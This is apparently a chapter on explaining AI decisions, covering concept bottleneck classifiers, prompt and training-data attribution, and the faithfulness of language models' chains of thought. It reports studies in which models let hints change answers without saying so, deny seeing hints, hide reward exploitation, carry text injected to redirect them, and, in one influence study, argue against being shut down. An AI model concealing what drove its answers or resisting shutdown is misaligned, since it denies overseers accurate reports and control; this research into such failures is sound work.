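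Using fewer concepts per decision reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in their own bird classifier with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The classifier was clearly more accurate with the real concepts when it used three to five per decision, but the random phrases worked about as well when it used ten or more. Even at low counts, classifiers with random phrases were much more accurate than chance.

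### Checking concepts against image regions

Srivastava, Yan and Weng also tried to make sure a concept is visible in the image. They labeled the training images with an object detector, which draws a box around whatever matches a phrase, and then trained the concept layer on those labels. If the detector finds no red head in an image, the image doesn't get that label.

However, they looked for each concept only in images of the classes that it was supposed to describe. A concept marked as present only in pictures of woodpeckers is almost the same as the label "woodpecker", whatever its name. De Santis and colleagues showed the effect of this by putting random phrases through the same procedure. With only one or two of these meaningless concepts per decision, the bird classifier was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network. Limiting the number of concepts therefore does not prevent the problem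 when a single concept can reveal the class.

When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped and the meaningless concepts were no longer effective. The explanations became odd in a different way. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, a black, white and grey bird, the main reasons were that it had no red shoulders, no stocky body and no large black spider. The concept layer had also learned its labels badly. Given one image with a concept and one without, it would score the image with the concept higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

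### Taking the concepts from the model

GPT-3 writes its list without access to the photographs, so it may include features that they don't show or that the image encoder can't distinguish. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that CLIP's encoder already uses. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as input, names each concept from the images that activate it most. A language model then rates the concepts, and those that describe the background are rated low and dropped. The resulting list is more sensible, but removing "water" from it doesn't stop the score for "webbed feet" from rising when there is water in the picture.

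De Santis and colleagues work mainly with ordinary image classifiers. Their method, M-CBM, has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations of a trained classifier into features.
2. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, names each feature from ten images that activate it and ten that don't. It may not use the names of the classes.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images per concept.
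4. A new concept layer learns from these marks, and a linear layer with few non-zero weights learns to decide from its scores.

The third step is needed because a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature responds to, and the value the autoencoder already provides may not match that name. Training a new layer on images that GPT-4.1 has checked makes the score follow the name.

They compared the methods at an average of five contributing concepts:

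| Classifier | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no concepts | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked in every image | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too expensive |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

DN-CBM, an earlier method, uses the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP and names each feature after the closest word. M-CBM was the most accurate of the concept classifiers on all three datasets, but it still lost 3 points of accuracy on birds, 4 on ImageNet and nearly 7 on skin lesions. The label-free method had lost only 2.4 points on birds with its looser limit of 25 to 35 weights per class, but it lost almost 19 when limited to five concepts per decision.

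M-CBM classified the shrike correctly, based on a "black mask across eyes" (contribution 4.64), a grey body with white underparts (1.75), white bars on the wings (1.60) and two concepts with smaller contributions. The first four concepts make up 97% of the total contribution. DN-CBM misclassified the same bird as a scissor-tailed flycatcher, and its leading concepts were "colors", "kramer" and "field".

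M-CBM builds a second classifier from parts of an existing computer vision model, although MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* presented it in March 2026 as a way to turn any such model into one that can explain itself. The explanations from M-CBM apply to the second classifier, which is less accurate and so must decide some cases differently. A hospital that wants these explanations has to use the new classifier and accept its additional errors. If it keeps the old one for diagnosis and uses M-CBM only to supply the reasons, those reasons are post hoc and may not reflect how the old classifier decided.

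The concept scores also depend on how well GPT-4.1 marked the images. Its marks agreed with the crowd workers' labels for birds only 69% of the time when it was given 25 photographs at once, as it was in M-CBM. With one photograph at a time, agreement rose to 74%, but this took 25 times as many requests. The crowd workers were not experts and made many mistakes, so neither figure measures GPT-4.1's accuracy well. A newer model might mark the images better. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open-weight model lowered ImageNet accuracy to 56.8%.

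Even with better marks, we would not know which part of a picture raised a score. If almost every shrike in the training photographs sits on a bare twig, the concept layer could learn to score "black mask across eyes" partly from the twig, and its scores would still agree with GPT-4.1's marks on test photographs. De Santis and colleagues say nobody has a systematic way to rule this out for any concept bottleneck. For a single photograph, one can at least paint the bird's mask grey, leave the twig unchanged and see whether the score falls.

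## Tracing a language model's answer to its prompt and its training data

Mara's bank couldn't inspect the inside of a language model, but it learned something about the model by editing her application and scoring it again. Anyone with API access can do this with any prompt by deleting or replacing part of it, sending it again, and comparing the answers. This is *attribution by removal*. It covers only the prompt, and much of an answer comes from the model's training text. Tracing an answer to that text requires other methods and far more access.

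### Removing examples from a prompt

Suppose the archivist uses a language model to sort the messages on old postcards. The prompt has an instruction and three worked examples:

1. "The soup was cold and the bed was damp" is a complaint.
2. "Love to all from the seaside" is a greeting.
3. "They have lost our trunk again" is a complaint.

The new card reads "Rain every day, wish you were here", and the model answers "complaint" with probability 0.80. The archivist would have said "greeting" and wants to know which example led to this answer. These invented results cover every combination of examples. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).

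| Examples left in the prompt | Probability of "complaint" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| None | 0.50 | 0 |

The simplest score is *leave-one-out*:

score of part i = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without part i)

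It gives 0.03 for the first example, −0.10 for the second and 0.06 for the third, so neither complaint seems to matter much, but removing both lowers the probability to 0.20. Either complaint is enough to produce the answer, so removing only one changes little. The same happens when a prompt contains three news articles that report the same figure.

Deleting an example can also change the mix of labels. Without the greeting, all the remaining examples are complaints, and the way its prompt was put together biased GPT-3 towards some answers. The archivist could test this by replacing the greeting with a different one. If the probability stays at 0.80, the mix of labels probably matters more than the seaside.

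A low score may also mean that the model already knew the answer from its training. To detect this, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds up the positive leave-one-out scores and credits the model's own knowledge if a passage's share of the total is below average. On the postcards, the first example has 28% of the total, below the average of one third, so this rule would credit the model's knowledge, when in fact the score is low because the third example has the same effect.

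### Long answers and hidden probabilities

Unlike a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list, a language model can word a long answer in countless ways. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. A user who sends the same prompt again will get a different text.

Someone with a model's weights can avoid this by placing the original answer after the shortened prompt and computing the probability of each token in the answer. The method doesn't work with an API that returns probabilities only for newly generated text, and OpenAI's reasoning models don't return any.

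Users can estimate the probability of a one-word answer by sending the same prompt many times. Twenty queries per prompt are plenty to distinguish 0.80 from 0.20, but about 3,300 are needed to distinguish 0.80 from 0.78 for the difference to be twice its standard error.

For long answers, users have to compare meanings. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) first gives the model only the sentences that supposedly mattered, and the answer should stay close to the original. It then gives the model everything except those sentences, and the answer should change. The explanation counts as faithful if the first answer is much more similar to the original than the second one is. This test depends on the measure of similarity, which might rate two answers as nearly identical when they differ only by the word "not".

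Researchers can also explain an open model in place of the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used yes-or-no questions about a passage to test whether different models rely on the same parts of a prompt. Models agreed less on which sentences mattered than on the answers. The median agreement score was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. An open model that gives the same answer as GPT-6 may therefore have based it on different sentences.

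### ContextCite

Leave-one-out takes one extra run of the model per sentence, and in one benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, the average article has 166 sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced this to as few as 32 runs. Each run keeps every sentence with probability ½, so about half of them disappear at once. ContextCite records the log-odds gᵢ of the original answer in run i and fits a linear model by minimising

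Σᵢ (gᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 if sentence j was present in run i and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ is sentence j's score, and b is a constant. The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, as in SpLiCE. Without it, 32 runs could not determine the weights of 98 sentences, because many sets of weights would fit perfectly. The number of runs needed with this term grows roughly with k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter out of d. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that k is usually small.

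An ordinary linear fit to all eight rows of the postcard table gives weights of 1.1, −0.7 and 1.3. The two complaints now stand out, because half of the runs that test one of them lack the other. But the fit predicts a probability of 0.35 when only the greeting is left, while the true value is 0.20, because a sum of separate effects can't represent the rule that either complaint is enough. Users can check for this problem by leaving a few runs out of the fit and comparing its predictions for them with the model's output.

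Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much the probability of a statement in the answer fell. ContextCite matched or beat rankings based on gradients, similarity of meaning and attention. Attention did almost as well on Llama but poorly on Phi. ContextCite also found influential sentences more reliably than an estimate of Shapley values, especially with few runs.

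The researchers hid instructions or strings of optimised characters in documents to manipulate the models' answers, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text first over 95% of the time. In one apparent failure, a string hidden in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, was supposed to make Phi-3-mini refuse to write a summary. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. This ranking turned out to be right, because the model also refused without the string.

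Removing sentences from the prompt can change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. Statements in an answer can also depend on earlier ones. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the previous sentence, so ContextCite may find no source for the age in the prompt. Using 32 runs also still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the original answer, although the same runs can explain every statement in it.

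### How influence functions work

To find out whether a web page in the training data affected an answer, one could train the model again without that page. Nobody can afford this for GPT-3 and billions of pages. An *influence function* estimates the result from the finished model:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, z is a training text, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the answer. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the training loss on z, so −∇L is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ enlarges the push where the loss is flat and shrinks it where the loss is steep. Multiplying by ∇f then gives the effect of that push on the answer. With N training texts, adding another copy of z changes f by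 about 1/N of its influence, and removing z changes f by the same amount in the other direction.

For example, a model with a single weight θ might be trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9, with a loss of ½(z − θ)² for each number z. The average loss is lowest at θ = 5, and its second derivative, H, is 1. The gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so its influence on θ is 4. Since 9 is one of three examples, the estimate is that removing it shifts θ by −4/3, to about 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The estimate is off because it approximates a curve with a straight line, and the error shrinks when each example is a smaller part of the data.

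For a language model with 52 billion weights, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, but developers stop earlier, and many sets of weights may be equally good. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, made the calculation possible for models of this size (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023). They used an approximation, EK-FAC, that treats each layer separately. For each layer, it combines two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with 2 million, plus a million correction factors.

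They also changed the question to what would happen if someone nudged the finished model towards z while keeping its weights and other outputs close to what they were. On models of up to 810 million parameters, EK-FAC agreed well with a direct computation of this nudge. They did not compare it with retraining, which would have taken too much computing power. The comparison therefore supports EK-FAC as an approximation but doesn't show that the texts it finds caused the model's answer.

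### What changed as the models grew

Grosse and colleagues looked for training texts that influenced the answers of four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One answer was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, in which it said it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the top texts only shared words with this answer. One was a news report saying that a government had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another text described a man close to death in a desert.

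The pattern was similar for an arithmetic problem about Natalia, who sold clips to her friends. The smallest model's example was a court document about clips on an elevator cable, and the largest model's was a passage that worked out an average number of friends. In the smallest model, English texts that influenced an English answer had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but this influence increased with model size.

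These examples suggest that larger models draw on texts with related ideas, while smaller models draw on texts with the same words. However, the researchers chose the examples to illustrate this point, and some searches covered only 10,000 texts preselected by shared words. The answers also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores came from smaller models without that fine-tuning. The scores can show how a pretrained model could produce such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it.

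No single training text accounted for much of an answer. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries plotted for the largest model, adding another copy of even the most influential text to the training data would not have tripled the probability of the answer.

Word order also mattered. A text had much influence only if the part related to the prompt came before the part related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a page that says "George Washington was the first President" should therefore have had almost no influence, even though a person looking for the source of the answer would have accepted it.

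### OLMoTrace and verbatim matches

A much simpler way to connect an answer to the training data is to search the data for the answer's words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a tool for OLMo, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with their training data. One of these models learned from 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace searches all of them in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. It has five steps:

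1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. An alphabetical index of the text that follows each position in the data makes this fast.
2. Keep the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judged by how common their tokens are. An answer of 400 tokens keeps 20.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and passages from the same document.
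5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Here it compares each document with the prompt and the answer.

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found those words in the training data, and the user could open the original web page to judge whether it was reliable. The tool also traced "I'm going on an adventure", a phrase from a story in the style of Tolkien, to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

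Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the model's answer. Suppose 500 training pages give the Space Needle's date in various words, and one happens to use the model's exact words. OLMoTrace finds that page, but deleting it would probably not change the answer.

Many facts survived such deletions in one retraining experiment. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. It knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts for which Wikipedia offered enough evidence. They then deleted the sentences that named both parts of a fact, and those that named only one part if that name was fairly rare, and trained a new model. The new model lacked only 261 of the 660 facts. The filter may have missed some spellings, and the new model may have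 guessed some answers from related facts. Even so, finding a sentence that states a fact is weak evidence that the model needed that sentence to learn it.

The lack of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much worse than another method did, because each renamed variable breaks the match.

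### Deleting the data and training again

The direct way to test a text's influence score is to remove the text from the training data and retrain the model. Even on a small scale this takes a lot of computing, because the training must be repeated from different random starting weights, which produce different models even on the same data. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that removes 50 texts one at a time from a set of 1,024 and repeats everything with 50 random starts, which takes 2,550 training runs.

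In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid this noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. They then work backwards through every step of training to compute how the weight given to each training example affects the final answer. To test the method, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, then repeated the fine-tuning with a different random 1% of the data removed each time. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. EK-FAC and TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions got worse when more of the data was removed, such as 20%.

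For every answer it explains, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model did. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to spread this computation over many answers. MAGIC also requires the result of training to change smoothly when the data changes slightly, and ordinary training often has to be adjusted to make this true.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) ran the same kind of test at four stages of a model's training on web text and mathematics. The median correlation was 0.99 at three stages and 0.86 at the other, when the model first began to get answers right. A correlation of 0.86 is still high, but it was lowest at the stage where people would most want to know what the model learned from.

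Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well attribution methods find the texts that matter most, which is a different task from predicting the effect of random removals. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents about them. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's success fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the invented names were easy to search for.

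They traced much of the problem to the gradient of the training loss, which contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. When the model has learned a fact well, p may be 0.99, so the token that states the fact counts for only a hundredth as much as it would without this factor. Irrelevant tokens that the model predicts less confidently then dominate the document's score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using log-odds instead of the loss.

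They tested this change by removing the highest-ranked documents from another dataset and retraining. A larger drop in factual accuracy meant that the method had done better at finding the documents that mattered.

| Method | Drop with the usual loss | Drop with log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| Simple gradient comparison | 7% | 23% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column also use a second change, which scores each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens, but this made little difference here. EK-FAC's drop of 30% is compatible with its failure on Gemma-2B, because a random 1% of the data contains thousands of tiny effects that partly cancel out, and a method can miss these while still finding the few documents that matter a lot. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported poor results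 in most of their tests. One reason they gave is that a change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour in a corresponding way.

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested influence functions on the abilities their models had lost after the deletions. They contrasted the scores for a correct sentence with those for an incorrect one and checked what share of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the deleted feature. The share was up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" and at most 35% for facts. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", it was at most 30%, while BM25 reached 100%.

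Many of the other sentences were still related. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". On Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top sentences found by one method named only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. The models may learn from such sentences, but the experiment can't confirm this because the researchers didn't delete those sentences separately and retrain the models.

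### Which models allow which methods

| Method | What it needs | Where outsiders can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove part of the prompt and compare answers | API access | Any model, including GPT-6 |
| ContextCite | The probability of a chosen answer after a changed prompt | Models with published weights, such as Llama 3 |
| OLMoTrace | The full training data, but not the weights | OLMo |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | OLMo and Pythia |
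| MAGIC | The weights, the data and every training step in order | Models that people train or fine-tune themselves |

Pythia is a family of small language models released for research. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used 18 versions, each with 154 saved stages of training, and found that literature had more influence early in training, while science and mathematics had more influence later.

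When a model's weights are public but its training data is not, as with Llama 3, outsiders can use only the first two methods, which trace an answer to the prompt but not to the pretraining texts. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model has the fine-tuning data and can use influence functions or MAGIC to study its effect. GPT-3's training data stayed private, so outsiders could never have used the last three methods on it.

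Even when the training data is open, an influence search covers only a small part of it. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens in most of their experiments. Ten million such sequences would be about 0.1% of the OLMo training data that OLMoTrace searches in seconds.

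## Explanations that language models write about their own answers

Mara's loan officer could skip the edited applications and ask the language model why it gave her 54. A language model can write a *post hoc self-explanation*, which gives a reason after the answer, or a *chain of thought*, which gives intermediate steps before the answer. Both are in ordinary language and need only API access. They also often convince people, according to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), but that helps the officer only if the explanations are faithful.

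Since a language model writes one token at a time, a reason written after the answer can't have influenced that answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model produces the reason in a separate computation, which isn't guaranteed to use the internal information that led to the answer. The model may instead infer a likely reason from the question and the answer, as a stranger could. Steps written before the answer can influence it, because the model receives them as input, but they don't necessarily do so.

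In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* expressed scepticism about self-explanations because language models are "exceptional at producing fluent, seemingly plausible content without any grounding in truth". Researchers soon tested this concern on GPT-3.

### GPT-3's explanations of simple puzzles

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) wrote puzzles for which they knew the correct reasoning. In a shortened example, Mary hangs out with Danielle, James hangs out with Thomas, Danielle is a student and Thomas is a plumber. The question is who hangs out with a student. The answer is Mary, and a correct explanation needs only the two facts about Danielle.

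The prompt contained 16 solved puzzles with explanations, placed either before or after the answers. GPT-3 then answered 250 new puzzles in the same format. A program checked whether each explanation was *factual*, meaning that it agreed with the puzzle, and *consistent*, meaning that it led to the answer GPT-3 gave.

| Model and place of the explanation | Right answers | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
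| GPT-3, before the answer | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3, after the answer | 52.4% | 52.4% | 83.2% |
| text-davinci-002, before | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002, after | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

(OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was a successor trained to follow instructions, and is not the davinci-002 that later replaced GPT-3.)

When GPT-3 wrote its explanations after its answers, most explanations supported the answer, but only about half agreed with the facts in the puzzle. This would be expected if the model made up reasons to suit its answers, since only a false statement can support a wrong answer to such a puzzle. Explanations written before the answer were factual slightly more often, but more than a third of them did not support the answer that followed. InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, once wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, and then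 answered that Atzerodt was older.

A false explanation was still a useful warning that the answer might be wrong. When the models gave the answer first and then the explanation, the two were either both right or both wrong in 78.4% of the puzzles for GPT-3 and 95.8% for text-davinci-002. Ye and Durrett used rough automatic checks of the explanations to adjust InstructGPT's predictions, which improved its performance on all three of their datasets.

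Neither measure tests faithfulness directly. GPT-3's explanation would pass both even if the model had guessed "Mary" and then found the two sentences that justify the guess.

### One question with and without a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness by adding a bias to few-shot prompts and checking whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority or made the positions of the right answers in the worked examples follow a pattern (described in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). The bias shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but their chains of thought did not mention it.

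In an invented example, a researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Neptune. The model writes that Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours and correctly answers B. The researcher then asks the same question with an added sentence, "A professor of astronomy believes the answer is C." The model now writes that Saturn is the least dense planet, that light planets spin fastest, and that the answer is C. The added sentence is the only change to the prompt, but the model's explanation gives Saturn's density as the reason for its answer.

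| Answer with the hint | Does the reasoning mention the professor? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B | Either | Left out, because the answer stayed the same |
| A or D | Either | Left out, because the answer did not move to the hint |
| C | Yes | Acknowledged |
| C | No | Unacknowledged |

If the hint changes 30 of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 21 of those 30, the acknowledgement rate is 70%. A model may also change its answer by chance, so a tester should ask the question without the hint several times to see how often that happens.

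Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint to test models trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When models learned through further training to exploit hints for a reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

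These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by Chua and Evans, found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models, even after allowing for false positives.

### Newer models and subtler hints

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The text hints changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was only weakly related to model size but varied a lot with the kind of hint.

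| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| A label in the question's data gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates also depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. For the table, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for key words first and used other language models only for unclear cases. It put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%, presumably because it accepted any mention of a professor, even if the reasoning then justified the answer in another way.

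DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The two percentages therefore don't show that the model became more faithful.

A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A user who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also mentions models that used a hint and then wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" in the final answer.

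In real products, a document the model looks up may influence its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, a cue showed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a file returned by a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's politics.

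Gema and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference; merely mentioning the preference did not count. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. They also did so less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between the message and tool rates ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

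The model probably sided with the user in some answers for reasons other than the cue, so there was no influence to disclose in the chain of thought. The researchers reduced this problem by using only scenarios where the model took no firm position without the cue. Their results suggest a risk for Mara's bank, whose prompts contain months of raw statements. If something in them lowers her score, it may be less likely to appear in the model's reasoning than if the bank had written it out in a sentence.

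The pattern continues in the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a second model read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought and judged whether a planted change had influenced the answer. The influence was harder to detect than in Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. In two sets of tasks it was harder to detect even when the chains were equally long, because the planted change shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In one of those sets, about patients' opinions of their health, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, so a chain of thought is not always more revealing than the answer.

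### What an unmentioned hint proves

Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and one that reports several real steps but omits another is incomplete rather than made up. In the planet example, the model may really have compared densities, and the professor's opinion may only have settled a close choice.

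This is a fair objection to calling every omission a fabrication. It is less helpful to someone who reads the reasoning to find out what influenced the answer, because the professor's sentence changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it. We can't tell from the transcript which account is right. *What Would Falsify It?* explains that the text would look the same whether or not the model used the unnamed hint while writing its explanation. Telling these cases apart requires access to the model's activations, as does comparing a model's stated method of addition with the one it used.

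The hint test can also miss other kinds of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026) describe two in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A model may need the extra tokens in its written reasoning as room to compute, even though their meaning doesn't match the computation. To detect this, researchers alter or remove steps and see whether the answer gets worse. A model may also encode information in its exact choice of words, in which case rewording the text without changing its meaning should make the answer worse. As of October 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a set of tests covering all of these failures.

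### When the answer needs the written steps

Using a professor's hint takes almost no computation, so the model doesn't need to write about the hint. But the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it produces the next token. If a long calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

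Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 by writing 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adding them to get 4,042. A researcher changes 282 to 292 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 4,052, it used the written number to get its answer. If it still answers 4,042, it either found the product in another way or corrected the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this kind of test and finds that the role of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty.

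*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that two earlier studies reached similar conclusions, finding that reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. It also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model may decide even earlier whether to use a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study in which Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's activations from before it had written any reasoning. The classifiers matched a language model that read the whole chain of thought in predicting whether the first model would use a hint.

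This argument for trusting chains of thought gets weaker as models can do more without them. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve half the time without written reasoning, measuring difficulty in minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes and GPT-6 Astra 30.9, according to OpenAI. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. But if that result is roughly right, Astra can solve many problems without the written reasoning that earlier models needed.

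### Explanations that help predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another language model then has to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It makes one prediction with the explanation and one without. The researchers calculate

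gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30% of the possible improvement.

For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain was between 11% and 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain information that a well-informed outsider would not supply.

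However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five of the models making predictions about the next answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. That case looked like hidden bias, but most did not. In predictions of people's income, explanations were more often misleading about education and occupation than about sex, race or age.

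This test's standard differs from the hint test's. An explanation can help predict the model's next answer even if the model came up with it after answering, as long as it describes how the model usually behaves. That may be enough for Mara, who wants to know what would get her the loan.

### Training models to describe themselves

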